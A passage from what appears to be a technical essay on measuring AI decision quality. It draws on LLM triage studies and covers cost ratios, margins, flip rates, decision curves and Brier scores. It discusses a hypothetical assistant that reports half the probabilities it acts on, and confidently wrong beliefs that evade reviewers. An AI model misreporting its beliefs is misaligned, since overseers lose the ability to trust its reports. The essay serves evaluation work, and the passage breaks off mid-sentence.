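Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the prompt's format affects triage recommendations, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself. The original prompt required a letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. On the researchers' own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of the 25 runs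 with letters and all 25 with free answers, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

The effect reversed when they ran the original vignettes on six models. On the four emergency vignettes, the models missed 17 percent with the original prompt and 50 percent when they answered a patient-style message freely. In every free-text miss, the model advised the patient to be seen the same day. The scale has no same-day level, so the scorers put this advice under "within 24 to 48 hours". A list of actions can therefore create errors if it omits one that a sensible system might choose. It is also hard to predict whether a format will raise or lower a model's accuracy. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) found that multiple choice lowered accuracy in a small open model but raised it in two larger ones.

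Fraile Navarro and colleagues also point out that the results depended heavily on the 16 variations. In the baseline version of each vignette, where the patient was a white man with no outside opinion and no trouble getting care, ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergencies.

More recent models have done better on other cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports 50 responses per model to high-risk respiratory cases. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. We can't determine from these counts whether the models misjudged the danger or set their thresholds too high.

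### The same cases with probabilities and costs

Yamin and colleagues tried to distinguish those two explanations. They tested two models from each of three families: GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4. They ran each model at three levels of reasoning, making 18 configurations. Besides asking for a probability, they asked for a yes-or-no decision about emergency care under eight conditions. In one condition, they gave no costs. In the other seven, they stated a cost ratio between a missed emergency and a needless referral of 1:100, 1:10, 1:5, 1:1, 5:1, 10:1 or 100:1, and asked the model to minimise expected cost.

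The main analysis used 576 of the original 960 case variants, made up of 64 emergencies and 512 others. It left out 384 variants in which the physicians were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department or a doctor within 48 hours. The researchers also used a larger set of 1,248 variants, which included those 384, now counted as emergencies, and 288 supplementary variants, for a total of 640 emergencies. The 288 matches the original study's 128 responses on textbook emergencies plus 160 on suicidal thoughts. The researchers fitted the implied ratios on the larger set because the fit compares a model's actions with its own probabilities and doesn't need a correct answer.

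The models ranked the main set of cases very well. On the larger set, the high-reasoning versions still had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.94. Their actions differed much more than their rankings. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48 percent of emergencies and needlessly referred about 10 percent of the other patients. With no stated costs, the other model families in the main comparison caught 94 to 100 percent of emergencies and needlessly referred 12 to 28 percent of the other patients.

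The default cost ratios varied widely between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. Yamin and colleagues describe the range as moderate to strong safety weighting, meaning the models generally acted as if a missed emergency was worse than a needless referral. A hospital that changes its model, or only the reasoning setting, may therefore change its triage policy unintentionally.

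Stating a ratio shifted the decisions, but not equally in every model:

| Configuration | Response to the stated cost ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, all reasoning levels | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with little or no reasoning | Stayed within a narrow range whatever the instruction |
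| Both Claude models, all reasoning levels | Moved in the right direction, but by less than the instruction asked, especially at the extremes |

GPT-5-mini is the most relevant model here because ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on it. When Yamin and colleagues gave the reasoning version a ratio of 5 or 10, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50 percent with no increase in needless referrals. On the larger set, the share rose by roughly 30 percent and needless referrals increased slightly. They conclude that an unstated preference against referring patients, more than a lack of medical knowledge, explains much of the reported failure.

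### How much the costs explain

There is good evidence that stated costs can change a capable model's decisions. It is less clear that unstated costs caused ChatGPT Health's misses, because nobody recorded the product's own probabilities for the event. Yamin and colleagues instead compared its published actions with probabilities from GPT-5-mini, which matched its decisions most closely among the models they tested. The version that Ramaswamy and colleagues studied is no longer available to the public, and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions and safeguards. Yamin and colleagues say they did not aim to audit the product.

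The threshold doesn't account for the whole shortfall. At the same rate of needless referrals, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than a fixed threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have. The gap was much smaller on the larger set. One explanation the paper offers is that the product did not apply a single consistent set of costs.

GPT-5-mini's improvement supports that explanation. Lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms. If a model catches many more emergencies with no extra false alarms, its earlier decisions probably made poor use of its probabilities. Stating the costs may then have helped by making the decisions more consistent, as well as by changing the balance between missed emergencies and false alarms.

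The original results also allow another explanation. ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of emergencies, but it also overrated the urgency of 65 percent of the cases in which the patient could have stayed at home, mostly by recommending a doctor's appointment. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it tends to avoid both ends of the scale. The re-analysis reduces the four levels to a choice between the emergency department and everything else, so it captures the missed emergencies but not the unneeded appointments. The apparent strong preference for saving resources could therefore be a tendency to choose the middle levels.

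ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 28 of 32 asthma responses but in only 5 of 32 ketoacidosis responses. A threshold that is too high could produce this pattern if the asthma cases had lower probabilities, but so could a specific failure to recognise that kind of asthma attack. It is hard to choose between these explanations with only four emergency vignettes. The larger set covers more conditions, but the physicians were unsure where to send the patient in 448 of its 640 emergencies.

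### Whether a system acts on the probability it reports

The method assumes that the reported probability is the belief the system acts on. Yamin and colleagues derive two conditions that should hold if this assumption is true, whatever the system's costs.

One condition is that the action should carry no information about the event beyond what the reported probability gives. Suppose an assistant reports 0.06 for all 100 requests in group C, holds half of them and executes the other half. If 0.06 reflects all the assistant's information about the risk, harmful requests should be equally common in both halves. If they are consistently more common among the held requests, the assistant is using information that its report leaves out. The other condition is that the assistant should not become less likely to take the protective action as the reported probability rises.

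The researchers tested GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the reported probability alone, then from the probability and the model's action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by an average of about 5 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, 6 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15 percent for Llama. The action still improved the predictions after the researchers corrected the calibration of the reported probabilities. Only Llama clearly violated the second condition, and only on the task about fever in children. So for the strongest models, the reported probability is an incomplete but useful guide to what they will do.

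The test assumes that the costs don't vary with the details of the case. If an assistant holds some requests because the possible damage is greater, and those requests are also harmful more often, it will fail the first condition even if it reports its beliefs honestly. Without this assumption, however, some set of costs could explain any pattern of actions, so there would be nothing to test.

A system can meet both conditions without holding the belief it reports. Suppose the assistant with the implied ratio of 9 starts reporting half of each probability it acts on. Its actions stay the same, and it still meets both conditions, because the halved numbers contain the same information in the same order. But the fitted threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the implied cost ratio rises from 9 to 19, the ratio the owner wants. Comparing the reports with outcomes would show that they are too low,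 but not whether the assistant underestimates the risk or misreports it.

Stating the costs can help separate these possibilities. If an assistant follows a stated ratio of 19 and reports the probability it acts on, its implied ratio will also be 19. If it reports half that probability, it will switch actions at a reported probability of 0.025, and its implied ratio will be 39. In the triage study, the implied ratios of the GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning stayed close to the stated ones, which is some evidence that these models reported probabilities near the ones they used. The Claude results are harder to interpret because the models would have looked unresponsive whether they followed the instruction only partly or followed it fully but reported less extreme probabilities than they acted on.

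Researchers who can see a model's reasoning or internal activity can examine the link between its beliefs and actions more directly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked agents' beliefs and action preferences as they reasoned through simple grid worlds. Reported uncertainty fell as an agent approached a decision, but individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in the action it favoured. When the researchers inserted part of the reasoning from another decision and forced the agent to act, its action followed the inserted reasoning. A probability elicited in a separate conversation may therefore not reflect the arguments the model produces before choosing a particular action. Repeating the action question at least shows how much those arguments change the result.

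## Measuring how far decisions lie from the threshold

An action alone doesn't reveal how close the system came to choosing the other one. Two distances are relevant, and they differ whenever the system's belief is wrong. The *reported margin* is the distance between the system's belief and the threshold, and it governs how easily the action would flip. The true margin uses the true probability instead, and it sets what a wrong action costs. Each can be small or large:

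| Reported margin | True margin | Example | Assistant's action | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Group C request (0.06) reported as 0.045 | Executes, but a slight change would make it hold | 0.2 |
| Large | Small | Group B request (0.04) reported as 0.40 | Holds every time | 0.2 |
| Small | Large | Group D request (0.50) reported as 0.06 | Holds, but a slight change would make it execute | 0, or 9 if it flips |
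| Large | Large, same side | Group E request (0.95) reported as 0.90 | Holds every time | 0 |
| Large | Large, wrong side | Group E request (0.95) reported as 0.005 | Executes every time | 18 |

The last row is the most dangerous case because the assistant makes the same choice every time, so repeating the request reveals nothing unusual, and a reviewer who checks only borderline cases never sees it. The danger in the third row is less obvious because the action is right and an agreement score gives it full credit, but a small disturbance would turn it into a serious mistake.

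When the belief and the true probability lie on opposite sides of the threshold, the error in the belief is the sum of the two margins. In the last row, the error is 0.045 + 0.90 = 0.945. A confident mistake with high regret therefore requires a very large error, which a blind spot can produce.

### Probability, log-odds and cost

A reported margin of 0.045 is large for a decision to execute. The threshold is 0.05, so a belief that leads to execution can be at most 0.05 away from it, while a belief that leads to holding can be up to 0.95 away. If the owner sent every decision with a reported margin below 0.1 to a reviewer, the reviewer would get every request that the assistant meant to execute.

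Measuring the margin in *log-odds* removes this lopsidedness. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), and the margin on this scale is the log-odds of the probability minus those of the threshold. A third scale multiplies the distance in probability by *M* + *F*, which gives the margin in cost units.

| Group | Probability of harm | Margin in probability | Margin in log-odds | Margin in cost |
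|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 0.045 | 2.35 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.45 | 2.94 | 9 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5.89 | 18 |

The last two columns compare the same two expected costs in different ways. Executing a request from group A has an expected cost of 0.095, and holding it has an expected cost of 0.995. The margin in cost is their difference, 0.9. Their ratio is about 10.5, and the margin in log-odds is the logarithm of that ratio.

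The choice of scale changes which groups look alike. On the log-odds scale, group A is nearly as far from the threshold as group D, but a mistake in group D causes ten times the loss. On the probability scale, group A is much closer to group B than to group D.

The cost scale is the right one for measuring how serious a mistake is. Log-odds are usually better for measuring how easily an action would flip, because under Bayes' rule a given piece of evidence shifts the log-odds by the same amount wherever they start. To reach the threshold, a group A request would need a clue 10.5 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, while a group B request would need one only 1.26 times as common. Probability suits errors of a fixed size, such as a belief that may be off by two percentage points in either direction.

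### An error smaller than the true margin does no harm

Suppose a system's belief *b* is within *e* of the true probability *p*, and the system follows the threshold rule. Then two things hold:

- If the true margin is larger than *e*, the action is right.
- The regret is never more than (*M* + *F*) × |*b* − *p*|, the error in the belief converted into cost units.

For the first claim, if *p* is above the threshold *t* by more than *e*, the belief *b* is at least *p* − *e*, so it is also above *t*. If *p* is below *t* by more than *e*, the belief is at most *p* + *e*, so it is also below *t*. For the second claim, a right action has no regret. If the action is wrong, *t* lies between *b* and *p*, so the distance from *p* to *t* cannot exceed the distance from *p* to *b*. Multiplying both distances by *M* + *F* gives the result.

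*When Does a Skill Add Value?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same two statements for the choice of whether to give an AI agent a *skill*, a set of written instructions for a type of task. The uncertain quantity is how much the skill would raise the agent's chance of success. Wrongly withholding a skill that would raise that chance from 50 to 51 percent loses far less than withholding one that would raise it from 50 to 70 percent.

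In the running example, suppose no belief is off by more than 0.02. Groups A, D and E have true margins of 0.045 or more, so the assistant gets all 750 of their requests right. Only groups B and C, with margins of 0.01, are insecure. Even if the assistant gets every request in those two groups wrong, its total regret is 50. Without the margins, the second statement limits regret only to 0.4 per request, or 400 in total.

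An evaluator usually doesn't know the true margins but can use the reported ones. If the reported margin is larger than the error bound *e*, the threshold can't lie between the belief and the truth, so the action is right. With an error bound of 0.02, the owner can rely on any decision based on a belief below 0.03 or above 0.07. Xu and colleagues describe a rule that abstains between those values, and they show that the true margin of any case where it abstains is at most twice the error bound. Here that is 0.04, so the regret from a wrong action on such a case would be at most 0.8.

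All of this depends on a bound that covers the error in every case, not just the average error. Suppose an assistant's beliefs are exact for groups A, B and C but just under 0.05 for every request in groups D and E. Its average error is only 0.027, yet it executes the 50 most dangerous requests, for a regret of 540. This is the largest total regret that an average error of 0.027 allows (20 × 0.027 × 1,000 = 540).

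Bounds that cover every case are also hard to get. Xu and colleagues estimate the benefit of a skill on a new task from the six most similar past tasks. With one run per task with the skill and one without, random noise alone contributes at least 1.1 to their 95 percent error bound. A change in the chance of success can't be larger than 1, so the bound can't certify any decision about whether the skill helps. Three runs of each kind per task reduce the figure to 0.64, which would still leave all but the largest effects uncertain. They therefore present the bound as an explanation of where errors come from, and say that certifying decisions would take more evidence or tighter estimates.

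### How many cases lie near the threshold

If a small error can only spoil decisions near the threshold, the damage depends on how many cases are there. Statisticians describe this with the *margin condition*. Tsybakov (2004), in *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning*, and Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers*, use versions of it for the case where both errors cost the same and the threshold is 1/2. For a general threshold, it requires that for some constants *C* and α

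share of cases with a true margin of at most *x* ≤ *C* × *x*^α

for every small distance *x*. A large α means that cases thin out quickly towards the threshold. If α is 0, the condition says nothing. Audibert and Tsybakov leave out cases exactly at the threshold, since either action is equally good there.

The condition gives a bound on regret in a few steps. Suppose again that no belief is off by more than *e*. Wrong actions can occur only where the true margin is at most *e*, so they make up at most *C* × *e*^α of all cases. Each of them costs at most (*M* + *F*) × *e*. The average regret per case is therefore at most

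(*M* + *F*) × *C* × *e*^(1 + α)

The bound on regret has one more factor of *e* than the bound on disagreements. If the true probabilities are spread evenly around the threshold, α is 1. Halving the largest error then halves the bound on disagreements but quarters the bound on regret. An agreement score can therefore understate the later improvements to a good system.

Tsybakov describes the two extremes of α. When the probability jumps as some feature of the case crosses the boundary, α is large and learning is easy. Learning is hardest when α is close to 0, which happens if the probability levels off near the threshold and leaves many cases nearly tied.

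The same condition determines how quickly regret can fall as a system learns from more examples. Take a probability that depends on *d* features, with a smoothness of β (roughly, the number of times one can differentiate it). Audibert and Tsybakov show that, with *n* examples spread fairly evenly over the possible cases, a suitable estimate keeps regret to the order of

*n*^(−β(1 + α) / (2β + *d*))

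With two features and a smoothness of 2, regret falls as *n*^(−1/3) if nothing is known about the margin, so halving it takes eight times as much data. If α is 1, regret falls as *n*^(−2/3), and halving it takes a little under three times as much. If no cases lie within some fixed distance of the threshold, regret can fall exponentially. The running example has such a gap, since no request has a probability between 0.04 and 0.06. Once every estimate is within 0.01 of the true probability, further accuracy doesn't change the system's actions.

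However, α and β are rarely both large, because a very smooth probability can't move abruptly away from the threshold once it reaches it. The condition also describes the true probabilities, so an evaluator can't confirm it from the probabilities a system reports. Whether it holds also depends on the stream of cases. An assistant that meets few borderline requests in ordinary use may meet many more once people start writing harmful requests to look routine.

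Audibert and Tsybakov showed that estimating a probability and then applying a threshold can do as well as searching directly for the rule that makes the fewest errors, and sometimes much better. Earlier results had seemed to favour the direct search.

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, extended the comparison to decisions with many options, such as choosing a delivery route when travel times are uncertain. In a simple simulation with one feature and two actions, the regret from estimating first fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, while the regret from directly minimising the cost of decisions fell roughly as *n*^(−2/3). Estimating first uses everything the candidate models predict, but the direct method uses only the decisions they lead to, so it can't distinguish two models that lead to the same decision in every observed case. Hu and colleagues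 say the simulation may not be representative, and that the direct method has advantages when the model is too simple to fit the truth. Their result still removes one objection to systems that report a probability and leave the costs to a later step.

### More than two actions

With several actions there may be no single threshold. The usual substitute is the *action gap*, the difference in expected value between the best action and the second best. Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used it to explain a puzzle about agents that learn from rewards: they often act almost perfectly while their estimates of the value of each action are still far off. The estimates only have to put the actions in the right order. They are sure to do so once each is off by less than half the gap. (It is half because one estimate may be too high and the other too low. With a single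 probability, one error moves both expected costs together.)

Farahmand tested this on a chain of 500 positions along which an agent moves partly at random. Each round of computation reduced the largest error in the estimates by about 5% and the loss from acting on them by about 9%. He also proved a general bound for two actions, in which the loss depends on the error raised to the power 1 + ζ, where ζ describes how rare small gaps are, as α does for margins. Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, state the condition for any finite number of actions, using the gap between the lowest expected loss and the next lowest.

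*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that a larger gap makes a wrong choice more harmful but less likely. Its method therefore weights each wrong choice in training by its gap. The claim that wrong choices are less likely where the gap is large assumes that estimation errors are no larger there. A system that fails to recognize one type of attack breaks that assumption, because its largest errors fall on the requests with the largest gaps.

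When there are more than two actions, the gap between the best and second-best can understate the regret of a mistake. Suppose the assistant can also make a backup and then execute, at a cost of 0.3 for a harmless request and 5 for a harmful one. For a request in group D, the expected costs are 0.5 for holding, 2.65 for executing with a backup and 9.5 for plain execution. The gap is 2.15, which is the smallest regret a wrong action can have, but plain execution has a regret of 9. The gap can even be zero when a mistake would be serious. If asking the user and sending the request to a reviewer are equally good ways of holding it, the two tie for best action on a request from group E, but executing that request has a regret of 18. An evaluator should treat equivalent actions as one before calculating the gap, and should calculate regret from the action the system took.

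Training can also produce a large gap in the system's own estimates. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) presents learning rules that widen the difference between the values an agent assigns to its best and second-best actions, so that estimation errors are less likely to change its choice. The gaps in such an agent's estimates are therefore a poor measure of how bad its mistakes would be.

### Plotting the margins

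The simplest practical check is a histogram of margins, which shows how many decisions are close to the threshold. Farahmand plotted a cumulative version for his chain of positions, showing the probability that the gap is no larger than a given size, and found that gaps near zero were very rare. He could calculate the true values exactly, but an evaluator of a deployed assistant normally has only its reported beliefs. It is better to plot these in log-odds, with the two sides of the threshold shown separately.

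Such a plot can make decisions look more secure than they are if the reported probabilities are wrong. Suppose an assistant reports and acts on half the true probability for every request. Group B then appears 0.95 from the threshold in log-odds instead of 0.23, and group C appears 0.53 away instead of 0.19. Every action in group C is wrong, because halving the probability moves it across the threshold.

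Replacing the beliefs with individual outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Treating each harmless request as having a probability of 0 and each harmful one as having a probability of 1 puts every case either 0.05 below the threshold or 0.95 above it, so the plot shows no near-ties. Xu and colleagues point out a similar problem. If a skill makes no difference and the agent succeeds half the time either way, comparing one run with the skill to one without it will make the skill appear helpful in a quarter of trials and harmful in another quarter. The evaluator needs frequencies over many similar cases, or repeated runs, to see the near-ties.

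### Agreement by margin band

Another check is to sort the cases by margin and calculate agreement separately in each band. Here are the results for the earlier pair of assistants, System 1, which gets groups B and C wrong, and System 2, which gets groups D and E wrong:

| True margin | Groups | Requests | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | B, C | 250 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.02 to 0.1 | A | 700 | 100% | 100% |
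| Above 0.1 | D, E | 50 | 100% | 0% |

Agreement that falls as cases get closer to the threshold, as it does for System 1, is the pattern that noise would produce. Low agreement in the top band warrants investigation, even if that band contains few cases.

The result depends on sorting by the true margin, or by the best independent estimate of it. Suppose System 2 makes its mistakes because it reports 0.005 for every request in groups D and E. If we sort by reported margin, those 50 requests fall into the same band as the 700 easy requests in group A. Agreement in that band is 93 percent, which is high enough to make the failure hard to see.

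Low regret is evidence of good judgement only if the test set also includes large margins, because bad choices add little regret when margins are small. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers an agent that chooses between two bets, exactly one of which will succeed. The paper measures regret as a fraction of the best achievable chance of success, so regret equals the probability of taking the worse bet multiplied by the gap between the two chances, as a fraction of the larger. If the chances are 51 and 49 percent, an agent that always picks the worse bet has a regret of just under 4 percent. If they are 90 and 10 percent, an agent with a regret of 4 percent picks the worse bet less than 5 percent of the time.

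### Flip rates

An evaluator can also test for small reported margins by running the same case again (*resampling*) or by changing its phrasing while keeping the evidence the same (*rewording*). The *flip rate* is the share of pairs of runs on the same case that end in different actions. If a system takes the protective action on a case with probability *q*, two independent runs differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most one half.

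A flip shows that the system is inconsistent. Unless the two actions are equally good, it also means that one of the two runs took the worse action, so the share of wrong actions must be at least half the flip rate. The flip rate sets no upper limit on that share, since a system that never flips may be always right or always wrong. Flips also differ in importance. The loss from each wrong run is 9 in group D but 0.2 in group B, so an evaluator should also report flip rates by margin band.

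Decisions flip most often near the system's own threshold, which may not be the owner's. If the assistant with an implied cost ratio of 9 treats all requests in a group alike, its flip rates are about 4 percent in group A, 15 percent in group B and 28 percent in group C. The rate would peak at 50 percent for requests with a 0.1 probability of harm. This test makes group C appear much closer to the threshold than group B, but under the owner's costs the two groups have the same margin in both probability and cost.

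A few repeats can miss a rare flip. If an assistant executes a dangerous request one time in ten, all five runs in a set of five will hold it 59 percent of the time. For a request in group E, that one-in-ten chance adds 1.8 to the expected regret. Xu and colleagues ran their agents at temperature zero, where a model picks the most probable next word at each step. Repeated runs then tend to agree even when a slight change in the input would reverse the action.

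Rewording a prompt can change a decision that stays the same under resampling. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' asthma case, resampling Gemini 3.1 Pro within either answer format would have given a flip rate of zero, but switching from letter answers to free answers reversed its action every time.

The evaluator can judge how serious a shift is by comparing it with the margins in log-odds. A rewording that doubles the odds of harm moves the log-odds by 0.69, which is enough to flip the decisions in group B. A rewording that halves the odds would flip those in group C. Neither would change the decisions in the other groups. It is difficult, however, to reword a request without changing the evidence. "Clear out the old logs" and "delete everything in the logs folder" may sound equivalent, but the second could remove a file that somebody needs, so an assistant may be right to hold only the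 second.

Even many rounds of resampling or harmless rewording may not expose a belief that is confidently wrong. System 2, which reports 0.005 for groups D and E, executes those requests every time, so its flip rate is zero, but its regret is 540. An assistant that decides at random in group C and is otherwise perfect has a flip rate of 50 percent in that group, but its regret is only 10. Choosing the system with the lower flip rate would therefore select the worse one. System 2's error can be detected from the outcomes of the requests it was sure about. It assigns a 0.005 probability of harm to 750 requests, so about 4 of them should turn out to be harmful, but on average 33 do.

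## Sweeping the decision threshold

Most of the regrets calculated so far use a single threshold, and so a single cost ratio. An owner may not know the ratio exactly, and two owners of the same assistant may have good reasons to use different ratios. To see how much a conclusion depends on the ratio, an evaluator can sweep the threshold, which means repeating the calculation at many thresholds.

An evaluator can sweep the decision threshold either by keeping the actions the system took and changing only the error costs, or by using the system's probabilities to choose actions again at each threshold. The two methods can rank the same systems differently.

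### Keeping the recorded actions

Let a missed harm have a cost of *L* and a needless delay a cost of 1. System 1, which gets groups B and C wrong, executes 9.5 harmful requests and holds 164.5 harmless ones, so its total cost is 164.5 + 9.5*L*. System 2, which gets groups D and E wrong, has a total cost of 94 + 39*L*. The totals are equal when 29.5*L* = 70.5, or *L* ≈ 2.4. System 1 has the lower total cost when *L* is above that value.

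| Cost of a missed harm (*L*) | System 1 | System 2 | Execute everything | Hold everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 183.5 | 172 | 90 | 955 |
| 10 | 259.5 | 484 | 450 | 955 |
| 19 | 345 | 835 | 855 | 955 |
| 50 | 639.5 | 2,044 | 2,250 | 955 |
| 100 | 1,114.5 | 3,994 | 4,500 | 955 |

When *L* is low, executing everything does better than either system, so the reversal at 2.4 is no reason to choose System 2. System 2 beats both simple policies only when *L* is between about 16 and 22, while System 1 beats them when *L* is between about 5 and 83.

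This sweep needs only a count of each kind of error, so it works even if nobody knows the system's probabilities. It suits a system whose behaviour won't change, such as a closed product with a fixed setting. It underrates a system that would act differently if given the new stakes.

### Deciding afresh at each threshold

For the other sweep, the evaluator needs a probability for every request. Suppose System 1 mixes up groups B and C, reporting 0.06 for B and 0.04 for C, and System 2 still reports 0.005 for every request in groups D and E. All their other probabilities are correct. At a threshold of 0.05, both systems act as they did before.

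If *L* falls to 2, the threshold rises to 1/3. System 1 then holds only groups D and E, and its cost falls from 183.5 to 51.5. System 2 holds nothing, and its cost is 90. The reversal disappears, and System 1's cost is no higher than System 2's at any threshold.

A wrong belief changes the action only at thresholds between the belief and the true probability. System 1's mistake therefore does harm only at thresholds between 0.04 and 0.06, while System 2's belief about group E leads to the wrong action at almost any threshold up to 0.95. A test at one threshold can miss such differences. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two sources' probabilities. If the sources report 0.3 and 0.8, averaging gives 0.55 and multiplying the odds gives 0.63. These results lead to the same action at a threshold of 0.5 but to different actions at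 0.6.

Remaking the decisions at each threshold measures what someone could achieve with the system's probabilities. It doesn't show what the system itself would do under new costs. The triage study tested that by telling the models each cost ratio.

### Decision curves

A *decision curve* plots the result of deciding afresh as a *net benefit*, the measure that Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 for medical prediction models. At a threshold *t*,

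net benefit = true positives / *n* − (*t* / (1 − *t*)) × false positives / *n*

where *n* is the number of cases. For the assistant, a true positive is a harmful request that it holds and a false positive is a harmless one that it holds. The factor *t* / (1 − *t*), which is 1 divided by the cost ratio, converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. At a threshold of 0.05 it is 1/19.

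At a threshold of 0.05, System 1 holds 35.5 harmful requests and 164.5 harmless ones, so its net benefit is 0.0355 − 0.1645/19, or about 0.027. System 2 holds 6 harmful requests and 94 harmless ones, for a net benefit of about 0.001. To draw the curves, the evaluator applies each new threshold to the probabilities, recounts the held requests and repeats the calculation.

The plot also needs two baselines, never holding a request and always holding it. Never holding produces no true or false positives, so its net benefit is always 0. The net benefit of always holding equals the share of harmful requests, here 0.045, when the threshold is 0. It falls as the threshold rises and crosses zero when the threshold equals that share.

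| Threshold | True probabilities | System 1 | System 2 | Always hold | Never hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.001 | −0.005 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0 | −0.061 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0 | −0.364 | 0 |

At a given threshold, the option with the highest curve is the best choice, so a system is worth using only where its curve is above both baselines. At a threshold of 0.02, System 2 is not worth using, because an owner that cautious would do better to hold everything.

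Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that a 0.01 increase in net benefit is equivalent to one more true positive per 100 cases with no extra false positives. It is also equivalent to (1 − *t*) / *t* fewer false positives per 100 cases, which is 19 fewer at a threshold *t* of 0.05.

Net benefit is another form of the total cost, equal to the share of harmful requests minus the cost per request divided by *M*, the cost of a miss. For System 1 that is 0.045 − 345/19,000, which again gives 0.027. System 1's net benefit is 0.0026 lower than that of the true probabilities, which is its regret of 50 divided by 19,000. When misses are very costly, a small difference in net benefit can therefore mean a large difference in cost.

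### Cost curves and Brier curves

Computer scientists developed a similar plot independently. A *cost curve* shows loss instead of benefit, so lower is better. In the version that Millard and colleagues use, the horizontal axis is again the threshold *t*. The two costs always add up to 2, so a miss costs 2(1 − *t*) and a false alarm costs 2*t*:

loss = 2 × ((1 − *t*) × misses / *n* + *t* × false positives / *n*)

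If the system keeps its recorded actions, this is a straight line in *t*. If it decides again at each threshold, it switches to another line whenever the threshold passes one of its probability estimates, and the resulting path is its *Brier curve*. Drummond and Holte's original cost curve instead takes the lowest of all the lines at each point, which assumes that someone always knows the best cutoff for the system's scores. Millard and colleagues call this optimistic because nobody may know that cutoff in practice.

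The Brier curve and the decision curve contain the same information:

net benefit = share of cases with the event − Brier loss / (2 × (1 − *t*))

At 0.05, System 1's Brier loss is 0.0345. Dividing this by 1.9 and subtracting the result from 0.045 gives 0.027 again. At any one threshold, the system with the higher net benefit has the lower Brier loss, so the ranking is the same in both plots. The rankings can differ only when someone adds up results across thresholds, because the factor 1 − *t* gives the thresholds different weights.

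### The Brier score as averaged regret

The area under the Brier curve is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability of harm a system assigns to each request and the outcome, which is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Brier proposed the score in 1950 for checking weather forecasts.

Varying the threshold *t* from 0 to 1 for a single request shows why the two are equal. The assistant believes the request is harmful with probability *b*. If the request is harmful, the assistant executes it at every threshold above *b*, at a cost of 2(1 − *t*), and the area under that cost from *b* to 1 is (1 − *b*)². If the request is harmless, the assistant holds it at every threshold up to *b*, at a cost of 2*t*, and the area from 0 to *b* is *b*². Both areas equal the squared difference between the belief and the outcome.

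Flores and colleagues trace this result to work by Shuford and others in 1966. Their own statement of it uses costs that add up to 1, but their proof yields twice the average regret, so the equality needs costs that add up to 2. They also measure regret from perfect prediction, which nobody can achieve with uncertain events. If the true probability is *p*, the expected squared difference is

(*b* − *p*)² + *p* × (1 − *p*)

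The first term is the regret defined earlier, averaged over all thresholds. It depends on the square of the error because a larger error affects more thresholds and produces more regret at many of them. The second term remains even if the belief is exactly right.

In the running example, the true probabilities have a Brier score of 0.0254. System 1 scores 0.0255 and System 2 scores 0.0441, so the Brier score ranks the two systems correctly.

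*Log loss*, another common score, also averages regret, but spreads the weight evenly over the log-odds of the threshold. This gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where one kind of error is far worse than the other.

### The dispute over implausible thresholds

In 2017 Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued that the Brier score is a poor guide to whether a medical test is useful, because it averages over thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues reproduced their simulation, in which a fifth of the patients have the disease. It compares a highly specific test with a highly sensitive one, which misses few sick patients but flags many healthy ones.

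| Measure | Highly sensitive test | Highly specific test |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Net benefit at 5% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Net benefit at 20% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Brier score limited to 5–20% (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The ordinary Brier score strongly favours the specific test. But the sensitive test is much better for a decision such as a biopsy, where a doctor might act on a 5 percent risk.

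The same thing can happen with the assistant. Compare Systems 1 and 2 with the earlier assistant that reports half the true probability for every request. Averaging over different ranges of thresholds, with *M* + *F* fixed at 20, gives these regrets:

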